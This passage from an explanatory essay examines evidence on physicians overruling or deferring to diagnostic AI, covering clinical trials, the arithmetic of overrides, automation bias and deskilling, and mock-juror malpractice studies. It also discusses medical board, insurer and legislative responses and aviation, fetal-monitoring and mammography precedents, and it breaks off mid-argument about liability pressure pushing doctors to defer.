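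The trial doesn't show that the physicians rejected good advice. The researchers had carefully developed the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians had to write their own. Of the 50 physicians, 29 used such models less than once a month, if at all. Some physicians may never have seen an answer as good as the ones GPT-4 gave the researchers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that nobody tested why the physicians failed to benefit. GPT-4's score when working alone came from only three attempts at the same six cases.

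### Trials with newer models

There is now stronger evidence that AI helps doctors. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a small but clear average benefit (*g* = 0.20) across 15 studies with 498 physicians. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 American physicians advised on cases that general doctors had sent to specialists. They performed better with GPT-5.4, or with any tools they liked, than with conventional resources alone. Physicians who had the AI but ignored it did worse than those who used it, though those who chose to use it may have differed in other ways.

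AI suggestions can greatly improve human decisions when the cases are unfamiliar. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then tried them again after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 59% to 83% among senior physicians and from 42% to 69% among less senior ones. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same cases a second time.

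There is much less evidence that doctors help the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians received an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. They were right 85% of the time when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone was right 90% of the time, but its lead over the clinicians who used it could be due to chance.

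| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Reasoning about written cases (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosing written cases (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 90% | 82% to 85% |

*RareLens* (2026), which tested a system for diagnosing rare diseases, found the same pattern. Physicians did substantially better with the system's help than without it, but not as well as the system alone. However, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) found that students with a language model outperformed both unaided students and the model alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that compared people alone,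 AI alone and people with AI. It concluded that people with AI did not always outperform AI alone, and called the evidence preliminary.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), by the group behind the GPT-4 trial, tested doctors' decisions about patients' care rather than their diagnoses. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, GPT-4 raised the scores of the 92 physicians in the management study by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes to each case. *AI Consilium* notes that here too, the physicians with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

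### How different errors cancel out

A doctor who is less accurate than an AI can still improve the AI's diagnoses if she makes different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Adding even one physician improved every model's results, although most models were more accurate than the average physician.

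Each physician or model could list up to five diagnoses. The most accurate model missed the correct diagnosis in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the average physician missed it in 49. But the physician listed it in roughly 10 of the 34 cases the model missed, and the model listed it in roughly 25 of the 49 the physician missed.

The researchers in this study combined diagnoses by adding up points, so no physician had a veto. A diagnosis got one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. Sources that had done well on other cases got more weight. Suppose, with equal weights, that one model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, another lists bronchitis first and a clot second, and a physician lists a clot first. The clot wins with 2 points, against 1 each for pneumonia and bronchitis, even though both models put something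 else first.

This works because there are thousands of possible diagnoses, so two sources that are both wrong will often name different diseases, while two that are right will name the same one. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong sources must give the same answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the benefit as greatest for open-ended questions.

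The models in this study, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and the best of them gained least from the physicians' input. Zöller and colleagues also warn that the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value, leaving out many common and simple ones. They think the gains they measured are probably an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

Groups are less useful when their members make the same errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes would have been right 75.6% of the time if people's errors had been independent, but they were right 70.5% of the time because people tended to be wrong about the same cases.

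### When a veto stops helping

Vetoing is harder than voting, because one person has to decide which of two conflicting answers to believe. Let *A* be the number of cases in which only a doctor's first answer is right, and *B* the number in which only the AI's is. If she keeps her own answer in a share *k* of the first group and a share *w* of the second, her veto changes the number of correct decisions by *kA* − *wB*, compared with always accepting the AI's answer.

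In an invented example, a doctor answering yes-or-no questions about 1,000 patients would make 200 errors by herself. When she and the AI disagree, she chooses the right answer four times out of five, so *k* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.2.

| AI's errors alone | Errors the doctor would also make | AI errors she corrects | New errors she adds | Errors after her review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 128 | 32 | 104 |
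| 100 | 20 | 64 | 36 | 72 |
| 50 | 10 | 32 | 38 | 56 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 80 |

In the first three rows, the doctor is no more likely to be wrong about a case when the AI is wrong. Her review nearly halves the errors of the weakest AI but slightly increases those of the strongest, because there are so few for her to correct.

In the last row, the doctor would also be wrong in every case the AI gets wrong, so she can't correct any of its errors and every override is a mistake. This could happen if developers trained an AI on doctors' opinions and it learned to avoid their careless errors but not the ones they all share. If instead the AI were wrong in every case the doctor gets wrong, she would be right whenever they disagreed, and a hospital would want her to overrule it each time.

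Real people seem to be worse at settling disagreements than the doctor in this example. Berger and colleagues examined more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and rearrest prediction. When correct AI advice contradicted people's first answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time, so *w* was 0.66. When incorrect advice contradicted a correct first answer, they kept their answer 80% of the time, so *k* was 0.80.

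In about 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. The reverse was true in about 13%. In 1,000 decisions, people would therefore overrule the AI about 243 times and be right about 104 times, or 43%. On yes-or-no questions, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, so these would lead to about 35 more errors than following the AI every time. These figures are averages, and in some of the ten datasets people with AI advice did better than the AI alone.

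Berger and colleagues recommend that a person and the AI judge each case independently, with a second person breaking ties. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where the AI was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. By the same rough arithmetic, the second person's overrides would be right about half the time, so the arrangement would only match the AI's accuracy. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

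### Radiologists' overrides in ordinary work

All of this evidence comes from experiments, where a wrong answer harms nobody. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in an American hospital system as they began using an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative results.

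At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully, and agreement rates can't show which. Patient deaths did not change. Some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. Unless their patients or skills differed greatly, at least some were relying on the AI too much or too little.

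Later scans provide only limited evidence about whether the radiologists or the AI were right. Where radiologists had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment can also dissolve a clot, and not every patient has a second scan.

### Automation bias

People can follow bad advice as well as ignore good advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes a human veto less useful because people catch fewer of the machine's mistakes. A doctor who always agrees with the AI is exactly as accurate as the AI, so her review doesn't improve the decisions.

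*AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became less accurate after receiving advice from a systematically biased AI. Visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, although the AI helped them most with the rarest diseases.

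This is a problem for Berz's hope that explanations will let doctors judge an AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference on average, but that average covers many kinds of explanation, and some may still help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment on radiology cases in which the format of a model's advice made a large difference, although neither its standard answer nor its list of possible diagnoses clearly improved physicians' accuracy.

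### Deskilling and the Polish colonoscopy study

Even a doctor who checks carefully may lose the ability to find what the machine misses. The most cited evidence of this deskilling comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The clinics then used AI in some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

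The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they began using AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The researchers suspect that the doctors were less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms found less when they expected AI support. If so, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill, and concentration would be easier to restore.

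However, the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The clinics with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

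The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 earlier trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. But in the second period the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with AI, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Severe deskilling could explain this, but so could patients with fewer adenomas or more hurried examinations. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per patient barely changed.

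The study is therefore a good reason to test for deskilling but not proof that AI causes it. Co-author Yuichi Mori told Scientific American that more studies are needed and that nobody has an established remedy. Some evidence also suggests that people can learn from AI. In *Tool and Trainer?*, people who had trained with AI and then worked without it detected 74.7% of cancers, while those who had trained without AI and then used it detected 70.6%.

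### What would make a veto useful

In the trials on written cases, the physician and the AI read the same text, so the physician can't notice a limp or learn that the patient has stopped taking his pills. The trials therefore don't test what may be a doctor's best reason to overrule an AI, which is knowing a fact it lacks, like the professor's broken leg. Their results count against overruling a better AI only when the doctor has the same information and interprets it differently.

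An AI's known weaknesses can also justify overriding it. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary-care physicians revised their plans after reading an AI's recommendations and made very few harmful changes. When the AI recommended a thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis, one physician refused to prescribe it. Earlier research found that language models tend to recommend more tests and referrals than doctors do, so physicians have some reason to be suspicious when an AI recommends doing more. Nine physicians are too few to show how often such suspicion is right.

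A doctor also needs enough practice to recognize a mistake without help. She could get that practice by recording her own answer before seeing the AI's. This need not make decisions much worse, since clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues who gave their opinion first did about as well as those who saw the AI's opinion first.

Recording both answers would also let a hospital measure *A*, *B*, *k* and *w* for its own staff, if it later learned the correct diagnosis. This would take a long time. If a radiologist was right in 60 of 100 overrides, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 50% to 70%, barely enough to show that she was right more than half the time. If she overruled the AI in 5% of scans, she would need 2,000 scans to reach 100 overrides, and the developer might have replaced the system by then.

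## Whom jurors, insurers and regulators blame

A jury considers only one of a radiologist's overrides, always one that went badly, while a hospital needs many cases to learn whether the overrides do more good than harm. No court appears to have ruled on a doctor's failure to use AI, so the best evidence about blame comes from experiments in which ordinary people read a fictional malpractice case and judge the doctor.

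### An overdose of a cancer drug

Price, Gerke and Cohen expected a doctor's liability to depend on whether she gave standard treatment, not on whether she followed the AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested that prediction on American adults in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy had harmed her. Her hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Of the 2,060 people who finished, 1,356 passed the comprehension and other checks.

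Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts have no malpractice juries and rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable decision:

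| Dose given | Dose the AI advised | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, an AI recommendation raised Americans' ratings of either dose by about 1.2 points, while choosing the standard dose raised ratings by only about 0.7. A doctor who gave the usual treatment against the AI's advice therefore scored lower than one who gave the unusual treatment on the AI's advice, the opposite of what Price, Gerke and Cohen had predicted.

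Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the American pattern held up three years later, but it had weakened. The effect of the AI's support had fallen to about 0.4 points, a third of what it had been, and chance could explain the difference between those two doctors. A slight change in the question's wording may account for some of the fall.

The lowest-rated doctor had overruled the AI to give five times the standard dose. People who defend human final authority seldom have that doctor in mind. A more typical case is a doctor who keeps to ordinary treatment when the AI suggests something unusual, and participants in all four groups rated her above the scale's midpoint.

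### A missed brain bleed

Every doctor in the chemotherapy cases had AI advice, so the ratings can't show whether having it made a doctor worse off. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that included a comparison without AI. More than 1,300 people judged two lawsuits against radiologists, one who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and one who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest.

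The radiologists made the same mistake in every version of each case, but participants sided with the patient more often when an AI had found the abnormality. In the brain bleed case, 73% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 56% when they read nothing about AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, and the difference from 56% could be due to chance. In the chest case, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025), 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality, compared with about 65% when it had missed it or AI wasn't mentioned.

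Some participants were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that are wrong. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the brain bleed, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from 50% to 34%. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic, and says they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts AI once they know it makes mistakes.

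The lawyer for a radiologist who dismissed an AI's warning needs to tell the jury how often such warnings are false alarms. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 brain scans show a bleed. The AI flags 40 of those and 95 healthy scans, so 95 of its 135 warnings, or 70%, are false alarms. It clears the other 865 scans and is wrong about 10 of them. A juror who hears only that 99% of its all-clears are correct may think the AI nearly infallible.

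The same researchers published a further experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and a radiologist had dismissed it. In one version, he looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, he read it before seeing the AI's answer and again afterwards. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint, reports in its abstract that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after a single reading and 74 of 140 (53%) after a double reading. The 95% interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

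The 53% is close to the 56% who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier study. The participants were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that jurors object more to hasty disagreement with AI than to disagreement itself. The experiment can't show whether jurors blamed the radiologist less because he looked twice or because he formed his own opinion before seeing the AI's. A version in which he looked twice after seeing the AI's answer could separate these explanations. If forming an opinion first reduces blame, hospitals have a legal reason to adopt the arrangement that Berger and colleagues recommend for its accuracy.

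### From mock jurors to verdicts

The differences between mock jurors' responses to different versions of a case are more informative than the percentages themselves, because every participant faced the same artificial conditions. They read short summaries alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and argue with one another before they vote. A radiologist therefore doesn't have a 73% chance of losing her case if 73% of mock jurors side with the patient.

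The experiments also cover only cases in which the patient was harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely harm is as well as on how jurors respond to it. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 1,000 warnings and five of them were for real tumours. Those five patients may have a claim against her, and the jurors' harshness matters only in their cases. A doctor who is very confident that the AI is wrong may lower her overall risk by overruling it.

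None of these experiments included a doctor who refused to use a system her hospital provided. Participants in Bernstein's comparison group read nothing about AI, so they had no reason to wonder why the radiologist worked without it. These studies therefore provide fairly good evidence that jurors would penalise some doctors for overruling a correct AI, but no evidence that they would penalise a doctor for leaving it switched off.

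### Jurors who blame the machine

Some jurors would like to blame the AI itself, which the law doesn't allow. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to judge invented accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a weight-loss plan that caused harm. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI.

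The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured the shift.

A doctor who uses a diagnostic AI could receive blame that jurors would otherwise assign to the machine. Suppose a juror would put 40% of the fault on the AI, 40% on its developer and 20% on the doctor. If the juror must leave out the AI and keeps the other two shares in proportion, the doctor's share rises to 33%. Where each defendant pays only their own share of a $300,000 award, she owes $100,000 instead of $60,000. But none of the scenarios was a malpractice case, and jurors might treat a doctor differently from someone using a chatbot.

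### What medical boards expect of doctors

A doctor can also lose her licence without losing a lawsuit, because American state medical boards license and discipline doctors. In April 2024, delegates to the boards' national organisation, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The federation says the delegates represented all 70 boards. The document's recommendations guide the boards but don't bind them.

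Under that policy, a doctor who uses AI has to justify her decision whether or not she follows its advice. If she follows it without a reason of her own, she may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". She can't ignore the output, and if she departs from it, she should write down why and be ready to defend herself if the patient does badly. Even when nobody can trace how the AI reached its answer, the FSMB expects her to offer a reasonable interpretation of it and explain why her response meets the standard of care.

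This rules out a strict duty to defer, since a doctor who applies no judgment violates her professional duties. But the policy also limits her grounds for disagreeing with the AI. Generally, her reason for rejecting its advice should be that following it would not uphold the standard of care. Surgery and radiotherapy can both be acceptable treatments for the same throat cancer. If the AI recommends surgery and the doctor prefers radiotherapy, she can't say that surgery would be substandard, so on a literal reading she lacks a good reason to disagree. The FSMB could reply that a doctor also falls below the standard of care if she ignores what an informed patient wants. That would let her reject surgery for a singer who wants to keep his voice, but not simply because she judges radiotherapy to be better.

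The policy puts much less pressure on doctors who don't use AI. The FSMB warns that doctors who underappreciate AI may not take full advantage of tools that help patients, but the warning is in a section on education and carries no penalty. A doctor who doesn't use AI also has no output to explain.

Other professional bodies also hold doctors responsible. The American Medical Association tells doctors that they remain responsible for weighing the evidence and making decisions that suit each patient. A clinician with a decision-support tool is "in the loop, and on the hook", according to slides from the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026).

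### Insurers

By changing premiums or refusing cover, insurers could give doctors a more regular incentive than lawsuits do. There is little public evidence that malpractice insurers charge doctors less for using diagnostic AI or more for declining it. They may not yet have the data, since claims can take years to arrive. In its *Policy on Deployment of AI in Healthcare* (2024), the European doctors' organisation CPME included AI insurance among the things it wanted to encourage.

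In general business insurance, the pressure so far is mostly against using AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. These clauses don't apply to ordinary malpractice policies, but a business that loses cover has to count that loss as a cost of using AI.

By contrast, the car insurer Lemonade announced in January 2026 that it would charge Tesla owners about half as much per mile while Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was steering. Customers who prefer to steer pay the higher rate, although nobody has accused them of negligence.

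### Laws against letting AI decide alone

Some legislatures have reserved particular decisions for people. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional has to decide, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer therefore can't require its reviewers to follow the software's denials automatically, but the law can't easily stop a reviewer from signing off on each denial after a glance. The ban also doesn't apply when software approves care.

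Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that forbids therapists to let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Therapists must also review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts, and each violation of the law can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Even if a clinical trial showed that an AI therapist got better results, a court would struggle to fault an Illinois therapist for refusing to defer to it, because deferring would be illegal. She could still have a duty to use AI for permitted tasks, such as keeping records.

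Neither law protects a radiologist who overrules a correct warning. A legislature can require a human to make a decision and still let a jury blame her for deciding differently from the machine.

### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah is testing the opposite approach. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax rules for companies that use AI, and it did so for Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor originally wrote. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Patients answer questions online and pay $4 per renewal. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The AI would then handle that class alone and pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

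Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Matching doctors doesn't show that the AI is better than they are, and urgent care differs from renewing a long-term prescription. The 250 reviews are also a modest test, because even if doctors found no mistakes in them, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%.

Most members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter dated 20 April 2026. They complained that the state had not consulted them and argued that only licensed practitioners should oversee renewals. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused, partly because a doctor was still reviewing every decision before it reached a pharmacy. In the next phase, doctors would review decisions afterwards.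 In July, 11 organisations asked the FSMB to push state boards to oppose such systems until further review, according to a letter that Public Citizen published. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported the same month that the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

The pilot doesn't let doctors veto a patient's use of the AI, but it doesn't require them to defer to the AI either. The director of the AI office told the board that individual doctors could not opt out, because patients choose whether to use the service. A doctor who thinks her patient should come in for an examination before another renewal can tell him so, but she can't stop him from asking the AI.

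It is also unclear whom a medical board could discipline for a harmful renewal that no doctor had reviewed, because boards regulate licensed doctors, not software. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a group to study AI that works with little or no supervision by doctors (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor, so an injured patient might receive compensation even if no doctor had made the decision.

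## How a duty to defer could displace human final authority

A doctor could keep her legal right to overrule an AI system but stop using that right if courts, employers and insurers penalised her heavily enough for doing so. This could happen without any new legislation, and few people might notice. Three older technologies show how pressure to use or obey a machine can build up: collision alerts in aircraft, heart monitors for babies during labour, and software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms.

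### Collision alerts in aircraft

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, known as TCAS or ACAS, that tracks other aircraft by radio. If a collision looks likely, it tells the pilots to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Russian crew received two conflicting instructions within seconds: their onboard collision-avoidance system told them to climb, and a Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend. The controller was covering two workstations alone and did not know about the alert. The Russian crew followed his instruction and descended, while the DHL crew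 also descended, as their own system had instructed. The collision killed all 71 people on board the two planes, including 52 children. If both crews had followed their alerts, the planes would have missed each other.

According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), no international standard at the time settled what pilots should do when the alert and the controller disagreed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, had only proposed training objectives that favoured the alert. Eight weeks after the crash, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) asked governments to make sure pilots followed alerts even when a controller told them otherwise. The letter cited a 2001 near miss over Japan in which a crew had also manoeuvred against an alert. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS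 II)* (2003) describes the stronger rules that followed.

ICAO gave two reasons for preferring the machine. The controller may not know that an alert has sounded, and a crew that flies against its alert may move the same way as the other aircraft. The second risk makes partial obedience dangerous. If both crews always followed their alerts, the aircraft would never move the same way. But if each crew independently followed its alert 90% of the time and otherwise did the opposite, both aircraft would climb or both would descend in 18% of encounters (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

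The evidence from real flights was less systematic but supported the same conclusion. *ACAS Bulletin 1* from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, described five events in which a poor response to an alert reduced safety and two in which an accurate response greatly improved it.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, objected in FlightGlobal that the collision-avoidance system could fail when three aircraft were in conflict, and he thought the Russian crew believed they were in that situation. He thought it was wrong to force pilots to follow algorithms that nobody had shown to be correct. He had a point about the software. Engineers had already proposed letting the system reverse an alert when one crew was flying the wrong way, and a later analysis found that this change could have prevented the Überlingen collision. But it can still be safer for both crews to follow a flawed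 system than for each crew to decide for itself whom to believe.

An explicit duty to defer does not guarantee that people will defer. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of alerts as followed. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports that pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Pilots did better if they had 12 seconds to respond, but still responded incorrectly to almost a third of the alerts. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL acknowledged that the study was not well placed to show directly whether these responses reduced safety.

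*Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, by the aircraft maker Airbus, recommends functions that include an autopilot able to fly the collision-avoidance manoeuvre itself. With that autopilot, the aircraft follows the alert unless the pilot intervenes, whereas without it the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre.

### Heart monitors in labour

An electronic fetal monitor continuously records a baby's heartbeat during labour. The older method is for a nurse or midwife to listen at regular intervals. American hospitals began buying the monitors around 1970, before any randomised trial had compared the two methods. *The Evaluation of Continuous Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring in High-Risk Pregnancy* (Haverkamp et al., 1976) then reported a trial of the monitors on 483 women. The monitors did not improve the babies' health, and the monitored women had more caesareans.

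Hospitals kept adopting the monitors anyway, using them in about 45% of American labours in 1980 and 85% in 2002. *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring* (Alfirevic et al., 2017) combined 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Continuous monitoring halved the rate of seizures in newborns but made no clear difference to deaths or cerebral palsy, and continuously monitored women had 63% more caesareans.

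Fear of lawsuits helps explain why hospitals kept using electronic fetal monitoring. When a baby had brain damage, the parents' lawyer could show the jury a worrying stretch of the recording and ask why the doctor had not operated. Parents of a healthy baby seldom sue over a caesarean that may have been unnecessary. Yet the recordings were poor at predicting which babies were in danger. Nelson and colleagues found in *Uncertain Value of Electronic Fetal Monitoring in Predicting Cerebral Palsy* (1996) that 99.8% of the babies with certain worrying patterns did not develop cerebral palsy. Froomkin and colleagues noted that malpractice verdicts continued after studies had undermined the early hopes for monitoring.

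Staffing also made it harder for hospitals to give up electronic monitoring. Listening to the fetal heartbeat at intervals takes close to one nurse for each woman in labour, while one nurse can watch several monitors. By the late 1980s the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists accepted listening as an alternative for low-risk women, but a hospital that wanted to return to it would have needed more nurses. It is easier for a professional body to stop expecting hospitals to use a machine than for a hospital to rebuild the staff it needs to work without one.

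### Computer-aided mammography

In 1998, American regulators approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies were encouraging because the software marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked on older films. But the studies didn't measure what radiologists would do after seeing the marks.

Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, soon began paying extra for mammograms read with the software. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without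 the software detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it.

That software was much less capable than the AI in the Swedish MASAI trial, so its failure is weak evidence about current systems. But its spread shows that a tool can become common because its use is paid for and its early results are plausible. No rule required radiologists to use it, and they could still dismiss its marks, most of which were false alarms.

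| | Collision alerts | Fetal monitors | Mammography software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pressure | International rules after two accidents | Lawsuits and staffing | Extra payment |
| What people had to do | Follow the alert | Use the monitor and justify inaction on a worrying recording | Nothing, though most radiologists used it |
| Did the evidence justify it? | Yes, mainly because the alerts coordinate | Not for routine use in low-risk labour | No |

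In two of the three cases, the pressure to use the machine was stronger than the evidence for using it. The exception was also the only case in which officials wrote down the duty and published their reasons, which gave critics such as Ladkin something specific to dispute.

### From an optional tool to an unused veto

A similar change in diagnosis could begin when a hospital buys an AI system and lets each radiologist decide whether to switch it on. At this stage, a radiologist doesn't have to justify leaving it off, and if she disagrees with it, she writes her own report.

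Using an AI tool becomes common practice when it saves time or brings in money. Managers may then set workloads that assume everyone uses it. If a radiologist is expected to read 80 scans a day with the AI's help instead of 60 without it, she can still switch it off, but she will have to stay late.

Using the AI goes from common to expected once colleagues and expert witnesses regard it as part of competent care and guidelines include it. Working without it then counts against a radiologist because it departs from custom. A court that followed *The T.J. Hooper* could expect radiologists to use the AI even before doing so was customary.

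These first three stages create a duty to use the AI, and the process could stop there. It moves towards a duty to defer when people must justify overriding the AI but not agreeing with it. The American medical boards' policy already advises doctors to record why they departed from an AI's advice. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a five-minute note, a radiologist who disagrees 20 times a day would spend 100 minutes writing notes. She will probably override the AI only in the few cases where she feels surest and accept the AI's judgment in the rest.

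In the last stage, the radiologist hardly ever overrides the AI, although hospital policy still gives her the final decision. If a patient asks who decides, the hospital can truthfully name a doctor.

A low override rate does not prove that this has happened, because radiologists may have learned that the AI is usually right. A hospital could learn more by checking how many of the AI's errors radiologists fail to correct. Suppose the AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 scans, and radiologists reading independently would catch 50 of them. If they overrule the AI only 10 times when working with it, they are missing at least 40 errors they would have caught on their own.

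### Why a doctor might follow advice she thinks is wrong

In a hypothetical case, a doctor is 60% sure that an AI's diagnosis is wrong. If she overrules it and she is wrong, she has a 70% chance of being held liable. If she follows it and it is wrong, the chance is 30%, because she can say she relied on a proven system.

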